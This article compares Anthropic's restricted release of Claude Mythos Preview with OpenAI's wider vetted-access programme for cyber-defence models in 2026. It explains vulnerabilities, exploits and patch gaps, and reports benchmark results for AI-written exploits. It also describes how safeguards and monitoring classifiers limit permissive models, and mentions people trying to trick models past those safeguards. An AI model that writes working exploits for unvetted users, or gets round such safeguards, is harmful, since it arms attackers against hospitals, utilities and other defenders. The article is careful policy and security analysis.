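# OpenAI and Anthropic on who should have access to AI for cyber defence, April 2026

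## What happened in April 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

In April 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on who should have access to AI models that can find flaws in software and work out how to break in through them. On 7 April Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would go to about 50 chosen organisations and not to the public. On 29 April OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan to give its own cyber models to a much wider group: businesses, security researchers and government offices, from federal agencies to municipalities, if they passed its checks. OpenAI also warned in the plan that attackers were already using AI.

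The dispute is hard to follow without a few terms from computer security. One small flaw is enough to explain most of them.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

In an invented example, a company sells a program that lets a clinic's patients download their test results. Each result has a number, and clicking on a result sends its number to the clinic's server. The server checks that the patient has logged in, but not that the result belongs to them. Anyone with an account can therefore read a stranger's blood test by changing the number in the address bar, say from 4417 to 4418.

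The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that someone could use to break in, steal data or stop the system working. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word more broadly to include weaknesses in procedures and controls. An exploit is the working code or method that uses the vulnerability to do harm. Here it might be ten lines of code that log in with an ordinary account, request every number from 1 upwards and save the responses.

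In the clinic's case, writing the exploit takes almost no work once someone has found the flaw. For an operating system or a web browser, writing one can be most of the work, because engineers have put further layers of protection behind the first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, reports that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, though it did write exploits that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that an attacker needs to be able both to find flaws and to exploit them, and a model can have one skill without the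 other. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to build an exploit unaided.

In the invented example, the program goes on sale in 2019 with the check already missing. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the company does not know about it. On 2 March 2026 a researcher notices it and tells the company privately, which gives the company time to write a repair before the flaw becomes public. The flaw is then no longer a zero-day, although every clinic is as exposed as before. On 1 June the company publishes a notice and releases a patch, a small update that adds the missing check. From that day the flaw is an N-day, meaning a publicly known vulnerability with a patch that many systems have not yet installed.

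The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. It is a few hours at a clinic that installs the patch the same evening, and about three months at one that waits for its maintenance weekend in September.

Those three months are dangerous because the patch reveals the flaw. Anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one, see the added check and infer what was missing. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and consider N-days in some ways the more dangerous case. Working back from a patch to an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks, which gave even a slow clinic some protection during that time. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes faster exploit-writing as something that could shrink the patch gap. Faster exploit-writing shortens only the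 fairly safe period at the start of the gap, since the clinic still installs the patch in September.

Real flaws follow the same course, sometimes very slowly. Mythos Preview found a way to crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, by sending it a few malformed network messages. Using OpenBSD's public records, the developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, traces the repair to a patch of 25 March 2026, which added one check to code about 27 years old. Anthropic described the flaw publicly thirteen days later. Any OpenBSD machine not updated by then was in the patch gap while a detailed explanation of the flaw was public.

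### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

The researcher and the thief in the clinic example both read the program, notice the missing check and write a few lines of code to prove that it matters. They differ only in what they do next. The company would run the same code after the repair to make sure it no longer worked. Security people call such a skill dual use, meaning that it is useful for both defence and attack.

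An AI model has little evidence of whether a request is meant for defence or attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The code may belong to the user or to a company the user intends to rob. A developer also can't easily build a model that has only the defensive skills. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching.

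A compromise that let everyone search for flaws but forbade writing exploits would deprive defenders of a way to tell which flaws are urgent. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw that looked harmless on paper, because a standard protection should have stopped any attempt to use it. Only the attempt to write an exploit revealed that the protection was absent at that point in the code, and that an outsider could take over the machine. Defenders with a thousand reported flaws and time to repair fifty therefore have good reason to want exploits.

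AI companies handle the ambiguity with safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring used to refuse or block harmful requests. Because legitimate and malicious requests look alike, safeguards also stop a lot of legitimate work. Companies usually address this by offering a permissive model, a version that refuses fewer security requests, only to approved users.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference by comparing how three versions of a model respond to similar requests. In the first comparison, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a scanner for affected versions. The version for vetted defenders writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks to test the exploit against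 a live website, the version for vetted defenders declines and suggests a safer check. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three, builds the attack and reports that it has broken into the test server.

OpenAI says it trained this first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which ordinary customers can use with standard safeguards. Mythos Preview was a stronger model overall, and Anthropic restricted access to it for all uses, not just cyber work. To a large extent, then, OpenAI was limiting who could use a more permissive model, while Anthropic was limiting who could use a more capable one. Comparing only the number of approved users misses this difference. The distinction is not absolute, because OpenAI had fine-tuned an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for some additional skills, such as analysing a program without its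 source code.

### February to May 2026

OpenAI acted first, starting a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) on 5 February. Individuals who verified their identity would get fewer refusals, and security teams that wanted more permissive models could ask for an invitation.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a programme for using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with a further group of organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from June, puts the initial number at roughly 50. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because it thought defenders of the most important systems needed a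 head start before similar models became common.

A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI added tiers to its programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to those in the highest tiers. The following week, the company demonstrated that model in Washington to about 50 federal cyber-defence staff and began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK), according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

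OpenAI published its action plan on 29 April. The first of its five parts is wider access for defenders, and the plan extends TAC to government at every level. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber at about the same time, and on 7 May it released a limited preview to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

### The contrast in the press

Journalists presented OpenAI's plan as one side of a disagreement with Anthropic. In CNN's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels of government*, Gold called it "a sharp contrast to rival Anthropic" and linked the difference to a wider split between AI companies that innovate as fast as they can and those that move cautiously. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* also contrasted OpenAI's expansion with Anthropic's "more cautious stance".

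OpenAI had encouraged this reading. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already accused Anthropic of promoting Mythos through fear, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI's statement in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* contrasts its policy with that of unnamed people who would restrict such tools to "a very small group of approved partners".

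The contrast is real, but OpenAI did not propose to give its most permissive models to everybody. Gold writes that the company wants to "throw the doors wide open", yet the same article says that users must be vetted, verified and approved. In its plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few selected organisations. It calls its alternative controlled acceleration, which means equipping trusted defenders quickly while keeping safeguards and monitoring, with stricter vetting for more powerful or permissive models. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* compares taking part to holding privileged, monitored access rather than buying ordinary business software, which seems a better description than Gold's.

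Anthropic published its case on 7 April, three weeks before OpenAI's plan, so it would also be a mistake to read it as a reply to that plan. Anthropic's argument is much more likely to have influenced OpenAI's. The plan opens by describing an approach that treats these systems as too dangerous for broad defensive use, and few readers in late April would have needed to be told that this meant Anthropic's. But OpenAI did not create its programme in response to Anthropic's, since TAC was already two months old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

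Anthropic wrote that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards good enough to block the most dangerous outputs. It promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose legitimate work those safeguards would hinder, similar in purpose to what OpenAI had started in February.

### Where the companies part

The remaining dispute is about defenders in the middle, such as local water utilities. They do not write the world's critical software, and Project Glasswing had no obvious place for them in April. OpenAI wanted to reach them, if necessary through security firms acting on their behalf.

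Whether that is wise depends largely on facts. OpenAI argues that attackers already benefit from mid-tier models, so delay leaves defenders worse off. It therefore matters how much less time defenders actually have because of AI-driven attacks. Both companies also expect other developers to catch up, including the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A two-month head start for 50 organisations would be worth little compared with a two-year one.

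Wider access should also turn up more flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone repairs it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. OpenAI's plan also works only if identity checks and monitoring keep attackers out of a programme with thousands of members, and each new member adds another account that someone could steal or misuse.

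Measurement cannot determine who should make these choices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company should not be among "the sole determinants" of who gets its tools, although OpenAI still runs the checks. Anthropic chose its own partners but suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to the work.

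## Anthropic's case for restricting access

On 7 April Anthropic published two long posts, one announcing Project Glasswing and the other giving the technical evidence. Together they make roughly this argument:

1. Mythos Preview can turn flaws in widely used software into working attacks, often with no human help.
2. Other developers will soon have models that can do the same, and some of them may be careless about who uses them.
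3. In the long run, such models will help defenders more than attackers.
4. In the short run they could help attackers more, particularly if AI companies release them without care.
5. The people who maintain the most important software should therefore get the model first, and use the time to make repairs.

Nearly all the evidence in the posts is about what the model can do. Anthropic based its claims about the future on the pace of recent progress and one historical comparison.

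### Why exploits worried Anthropic more than flaws

The big change from Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, to Anthropic's April model was in the ability to write exploits. Anthropic's follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), calls this ability one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release.

A single flaw often lets an attacker do only one small thing that should be forbidden, such as reading off-limits memory, so attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get through a system's layers of protection. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws in Linux into one working exploit. They also point out that some protections are hard barriers, while others mainly make an attack tedious. Tedium is much less of an obstacle to a model running in hundreds of copies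 than to a human attacker, so protections that depend on it may now be much weaker.

The same team gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. Another, which had to combine two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

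The need for skill had also limited the number of attackers. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight, and had a complete working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote, and Anthropic does not say how many similar attempts failed. If the result is at all typical, though, the number of people capable of a serious attack could grow quickly.

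Anthropic also had a recent case of misuse to consider. In 2025, the company disclosed an attack by a Chinese state-sponsored group on roughly 30 targets (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its …*). The group used AI agents for most of the tactical work, and those agents ran on much weaker models than Mythos Preview.

Sceptics could point out that AI companies have given such warnings before. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless. The commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that the cases differ because OpenAI was acting on a general worry about a new technology, whereas Anthropic could name a specific harm. A general release would have given anyone with a credit card exploits for most of the world's software, on this account. That seems right about the kind of reason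 Anthropic had, but whether it was a good reason depends on the tests.

### The comparison with fuzzers

A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and records which ones make it crash. When fuzzers first became widely used, some people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers did. But defenders gained more in the end, and a project called OSS-Fuzz now routinely runs fuzzers on important open-source software.

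Anthropic expects language models to go the same way. Developers can run a model on new code before releasing it, so they can look for flaws before attackers do. They don't have this advantage with code already in use, and many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. On this view, the dangerous period lasts until defenders have worked through the old code.

The comparison supports Anthropic's optimism about the long run better than it supports restricting access. AFL, one of the best-known fuzzers, is free for anyone to download, and defenders still benefited more than attackers, so someone who favours wide access could cite the same history. The best answer is probably that a fuzzer only reports a crash, while Mythos Preview can also work out whether the crash is useful and build an attack from it. With a fuzzer, a person with rare skills still has to do that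 work, which slowed attackers down while defenders learned to use the tool.

In April Anthropic said only that it would "not be long" before similar models appeared elsewhere. In an earlier draft announcement, which it had accidentally made public, the company predicted a wave of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Nolan. In late May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to be widely available in six to twelve months.

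### How Anthropic searched for flaws

The researchers ran each search in a container, a sealed-off software environment with no internet connection, which held the program under test and its source code. They started a copy of Mythos Preview there and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It finished by either reporting a flaw and demonstrating it or concluding that there was none.

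Many copies of the model working on the same program would tend to report the same flaw, so the researchers assigned each copy a different file. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only lists fixed values would get a 1, and a file that handles logins or data from the internet might get a 5. They started with the files rated 5 and worked down. Another copy then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important, which removed flaws that would affect almost nobody.

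People chose the targets and wrote the prompt, but in almost every case they did nothing between the prompt and the report. Most of the method is easy to copy, which matters for Anthropic's argument because an attacker with the model would not have needed the company's expertise.

The team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it. An automatic checker can confirm such errors, so a false report from the model can't easily be mistaken for a real flaw. Mistakes in a program's logic, like the missing check in the clinic example, don't cause a crash that a checker can detect. Carlini and colleagues say that the model found many of these too, but that they could not confirm them with the same near-certainty.

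### The Firefox test

Anthropic tested whether its older model, Opus 4.6, and its newer one, Mythos Preview, could write exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in version 147, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them in version 148. The exploits targeted the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

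According to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, the model received 50 groups of crashes and made five attempts starting from each. It succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72%. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which code in a web page should never be able to do. But Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page even after an attacker has broken the JavaScript engine, so none of the 181 exploits was a complete attack on Firefox as people use it.

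Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, which the model picked out as the most promising wherever it started. When Anthropic reran the test without those two, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a third-party summary of the system card's charts. The share of attempts with at least partial success hardly changed, at about 85%, and Opus 4.6 had almost no full successes.

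The jump from 2 to 181 therefore reflects greater reliability more than a wider range of exploitable flaws. Mythos Preview could recognise two good flaws and exploit them nearly every time. That is enough for an attacker, who needs only one way in. The 4.4% is a better guide than the 72% to how many of the world's flaws had become exploitable.

### A thousand open-source projects

In a broader test, Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the code. The company grades the worst crash the model can cause on a five-tier severity scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

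| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | roughly 250 to 275 | 1 | none | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a few | a few | 10 |

The model took complete control in only ten of 7,000 attempts, but all ten programs were fully patched. It also had just one attempt at each entry point, and a determined attacker would make more. Minor crashes only slightly more than doubled, so here too the new model stands out mainly for the severity of what it could do.

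### Two old flaws and the price of finding them

Anthropic could describe only a few of the flaws because nearly all were still unpatched. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was in code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code checked one end of a range of numbers but not the other. This was harmless by itself, but combined with a weakness in how the system compared very large numbers, it let a sender create a situation the programmers had assumed was impossible, which crashed the machine.

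The 16-year-old flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. Two parts of its code had different limits for counting the pieces of a picture, so a file with an extremely large number of pieces could make the program write outside its memory. The original mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic says that automated tools had run the flawed line five million times without catching the problem. Random testing would catch it only by producing a very unusual file, while someone reading the code could notice that the two limits differed.

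The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are good evidence that the model finds bugs that people and tools had missed for many years, but neither illustrates the danger that worried Anthropic most. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The FreeBSD flaw is better evidence for restricting access, because the model also wrote an exploit for it that gave an outsider full control.

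Anthropic searched OpenBSD with 1,000 runs for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone with $50 could have found it, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Somebody who paid for a single run would almost certainly have missed the flaw, so the cost of the whole search is the better figure for the cost of finding it.

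The $20,000 paid for all 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 of them, each cost about $500. But the $20,000 does not include checking reports and writing patches, which defenders have to pay for and attackers mostly don't. Anthropic's argument does not depend on the $50 figure, since plenty of criminal groups could afford $20,000.

### How serious the flaws were

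Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. The model had assigned most of those ratings. To check them, Anthropic hired security contractors, who had reviewed 198 reports by the time of the announcement. Their ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

The model's severity ratings were less accurate in a larger sample. By 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The 62.4% counts false alarms as wrong ratings, which the April figure of 89% may not. Among the real flaws alone, the share is 69%, well below the April figure.

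The software's maintainers were even less impressed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

The claim of "thousands" still holds. In May, Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws the model had rated as serious in open-source software would prove to be serious. But the April sample made the model's judgement look better than the later evidence supports.

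### What the May follow-up added

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough to measure it. By late May, academic researchers had produced two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic published results on both.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and many other programs. The model gets the vulnerable version and the patch, and automatic checks score its progress through 16 steps towards a full exploit. The test keeps V8's internal sandbox switched on, which partly answers the main complaint about the Firefox test. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions. The only other successes on the scoreboard,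 in two cases, came from a model using its developer's private tools.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, Linux and many open-source projects. Each attempt lasts two hours, with some protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17%, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also updated its own benchmark, which uses smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). In a simulation based on 12 real thefts, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

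These results make the claim about exploits considerably stronger, because outsiders designed the two larger tests. The tests were not fully independent, since Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, although the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts for its benchmark. Both tests also start from a known flaw, so they measure what an attacker could do with an N-day rather than the whole path from discovery to attack. Other outside evidence by then included the UK AI Security Institute's report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. However, ExploitGym also found that another model could frequently write exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, so Anthropic's lead in this skill was already incomplete in May.

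### The terms of Project Glasswing

The organisations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, to examine programs without the source code, and to test their systems by attacking them.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source organisations: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners would share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic would publish a report on the results within 90 days, by 6 July.

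The system card describes classifiers, automatic filters that monitored the Glasswing partners' work for three kinds of activity: plainly prohibited work such as writing computer worms, risky work such as developing exploits, and common work such as searching for flaws. Anthropic planned to block the prohibited work and most of the risky work in later models for the general public. It blocked none of the three for Glasswing partners, so the careful choice of partners was the main protection against misuse.

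Anthropic promised wider access to other models of this class, but not to Mythos Preview itself. The promise depended on better safeguards, which the company would first try out on a less dangerous Opus model. It did not say how well these safeguards would have to work, and according to the system card, its formal safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for judging when the restriction should end.

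On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), it released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explains in its system card that Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, and that Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The public therefore got a model of this class nine weeks after the original announcement, but without the cyber abilities in dispute.

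### What outsiders could check

In April, readers had to take most of Anthropic's claims on trust. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so the company had a good reason to withhold them, but doing so would also have hidden any exaggeration. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, notes that the launch material identified only one of the model's discoveries, the FreeBSD flaw, by its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

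Anthropic responded by publishing hashes of the documents it was withholding. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Any change to the document produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. If Anthropic published a hash in April and the matching report in August, readers could be sure that it had that exact report in April. It promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw.

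A hash proves nothing about a document's quality, and Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files could be empty. The hashes therefore gave readers in April little reason to believe Anthropic, although they made it more likely that a bluff would be exposed.

Anthropic was slow to follow through at first. It opened a public ledger of hashes on 22 May, but about three weeks later Garrity found that the FreeBSD flaw was missing from it. Anthropic had also published no details of ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit in its disclosure policy. By 2 November, the ledger on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) had 7,349 entries, and the FreeBSD flaw was among the published findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can download a published report, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. Entries don't identify the project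 concerned until the disclosure period is over, so outsiders still can't check claims until months after they are made.

Organisations with access could judge sooner. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports to open-source projects were mostly known as "unwanted slop". Mozilla says it then fixed an unprecedented number of hidden security flaws in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview and other models. Anthropic puts the number at 271 in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla had to fix the flaws itself, so it was well placed to notice if the reports were worthless. Results were less impressive for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings and confirmed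 one as a vulnerability, according to Garrity's later article.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and he objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing details. Even if he is right, his first point only slightly weakens the case for restriction, because Carlini and colleagues themselves call publicly available models "extremely competent" at finding flaws and base their case mainly on exploits. His complaint about trust is harder to answer. Another critic, flyingpenguin, advised organisations in *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) to postpone any decision that depended on Anthropic's claims until July, when the promised report was due. Anthropic had published a first progress report in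 May, 45 days into the programme, but much of it consisted of totals that outsiders could not yet verify.

### What a head start does for everyone else

In April, only about 50 organisations out of millions had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's main reply is that others benefit through software updates. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer, even without access to the model. This is a good argument for giving the model first to the makers of widely used software.

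It works less well for organisations that are slow to install updates. Each new patch opens a patch gap for them, and Glasswing partners were soon issuing many more patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual. A local water utility that updates its systems twice a year would have more published flaws left unpatched between updates. The partners' work also wouldn't fix flaws in a program that a contractor wrote for that utility alone.

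Carlini and colleagues urged defenders outside the programme to start with the models they could already buy, since Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked. Open-source maintainers could apply for access to Mythos Preview. In May Anthropic began giving qualifying customers, on request, the tools that it and its partners had built for the programme. These tools did not give customers Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits.

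Most of the money went to searching for flaws. At the OpenBSD price of under $20 a run, $100 million in credits would pay for more than five million runs. The $4 million in donations was for the open-source groups that would have to deal with many of the results. Partners could also spend their credits on writing patches, so the imbalance is less extreme than $100 million to $4 million, but a volunteer maintainer outside the programme could expect many more reports and little more help.

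In its May report Anthropic wrote that Glasswing gives the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage", by which it meant an advantage over attackers. The partners also gained an advantage over other defenders. Attackers who find the large software companies harder to break into may turn to organisations that never had the model.

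## OpenAI's case for broad access among verified defenders

OpenAI's plan of 29 April is largely about the organisations that Project Glasswing left out. OpenAI treats their weakness as a national security problem. Its case depends on the claim that the American lead in these models will not last, and Anthropic mostly agrees with that claim.

### Why OpenAI thinks delay is dangerous

OpenAI begins its argument by saying that attackers already use AI to improve phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), scout targets automatically, write malicious software faster and avoid detection. Mid-tier models are already a real help with this work, so keeping the best model from the public does little to stop it.

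OpenAI also thinks advanced cyber models will almost certainly become available worldwide, because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source alternatives improve. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the cyber abilities of open-weight models lag by only a few months. If that is right, restricting access can only delay the spread of these abilities, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

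The defenders OpenAI has in mind include hospitals, water utilities, school districts, banks and local governments as well as software companies. Many of them run old systems that the makers no longer support, or install patches irregularly. In the plan, OpenAI concludes that the best way to reduce national risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt.

Anthropic also wanted to use a temporary lead for defence. Baker's reasoning was similar in early April, when she discussed a forthcoming OpenAI model known as Spud. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reports that she wanted defenders to have a chance to understand the model, and perhaps to patch flaws with it, as it became widely available. The companies disagree mainly about how many defenders need the tools themselves and how many will be safe enough if others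 repair the software they use.

Software updates cannot fix every security problem. Brockman asked an ordinary, publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including a missing setting that let strangers forge emails from his address and an unencrypted connection between two of the services he used. No software maker could have fixed these for him, because they came from how he had set up the site. A hospital with hundreds of connected systems presumably has many more such problems, and no Glasswing partner would look for them.

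The example is good evidence for giving defenders AI, but weaker evidence for giving them restricted AI, because Brockman used a model that anyone could buy. The claim about mid-tier models has a similar limitation, since if they are good enough for attackers, they should also be good enough for much defensive work. OpenAI partly accepts this. In May it recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access to most security teams, and kept GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised test attacks.

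The mid-tier argument is strongest as a case for fewer refusals for legitimate users. The plan describes attackers who spread their work over several models, accounts and platforms, so a refusal from one model may hinder them very little. A hospital's security team with one approved supplier can't get around a refusal so easily. But it doesn't follow that thousands of teams should have a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview.

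### The principles of 14 April

OpenAI explained the reasoning behind its programme two weeks before the plan, in the post that introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. The first of its three principles is democratised access, which means making the tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. OpenAI wants to decide who qualifies using clear, objective criteria, including identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and to automate these decisions over time.

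Iterative deployment, the second principle, means releasing models carefully, watching what happens, and adjusting the models and their safeguards. OpenAI hopes to learn from real use how much a particular model helps defenders and attackers, and how people try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted better safeguards before a general release.

The third principle, ecosystem resilience, covers grants, help for open-source projects and tools for repairing software. One such tool, Codex Security, monitors a project's code, checks whether suspected flaws are real and proposes fixes. OpenAI says the tool had contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of critical or high-severity vulnerabilities since its recent launch. This figure is more useful than a count of flaws found, because a repaired flaw no longer endangers anyone who installs the update. But "contributed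 to" could mean anything from writing the whole patch to flagging a problem a maintainer already knew about.

The post also contains OpenAI's most direct objection to Anthropic's approach, though it doesn't name Anthropic. OpenAI does not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The point about practicality is persuasive, because a company's staff can choose 50 partners by hand but can't assess every hospital and town council that might have a good reason to apply.

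The other half of OpenAI's case is about fairness, which Sam Altman put more harshly. Neowin reported that he compared Anthropic's offer to building a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". The comparison is unfair in at least one respect, because the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit the company was giving participants.

Baker made the point more moderately to CNN, saying that OpenAI had to help everyone who needed cyber defence and "not just reserve it for the Fortune 50", the largest American companies. Gold also reports her saying that OpenAI would take "some guidance from the White House" on where to direct the effort. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI makes central decisions too, since it writes the criteria, sets the tiers and approves the users.

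The objection to central choice fits the lower tiers of OpenAI's programme much better than the top one. In the lower tiers, an individual could get fewer refusals by passing an automated identity check. For GPT-5.4-Cyber, in the top tier, existing members could only express interest, and OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's post, which Willison (2026) called "difficult to follow", did not give the criteria for joining that group. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as converging on selective access.

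### Why OpenAI did not wait for a dangerous model

In the same post OpenAI argues that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on who is using the model, the evidence that they are trustworthy, and how much access they have. OpenAI therefore wants to offer general models widely with safeguards, and to control the riskier abilities separately.

OpenAI also argued that a company that waits for a future model to reach a certain level of ability may act too late, because a model's abilities can grow after its release. It had seen people get much more out of existing models by building better software around them and letting them work for longer. OpenAI began cyber-specific safety training with GPT-5.2, and by GPT-5.4 it was rating its models "high" for cyber ability under its own safety policy.

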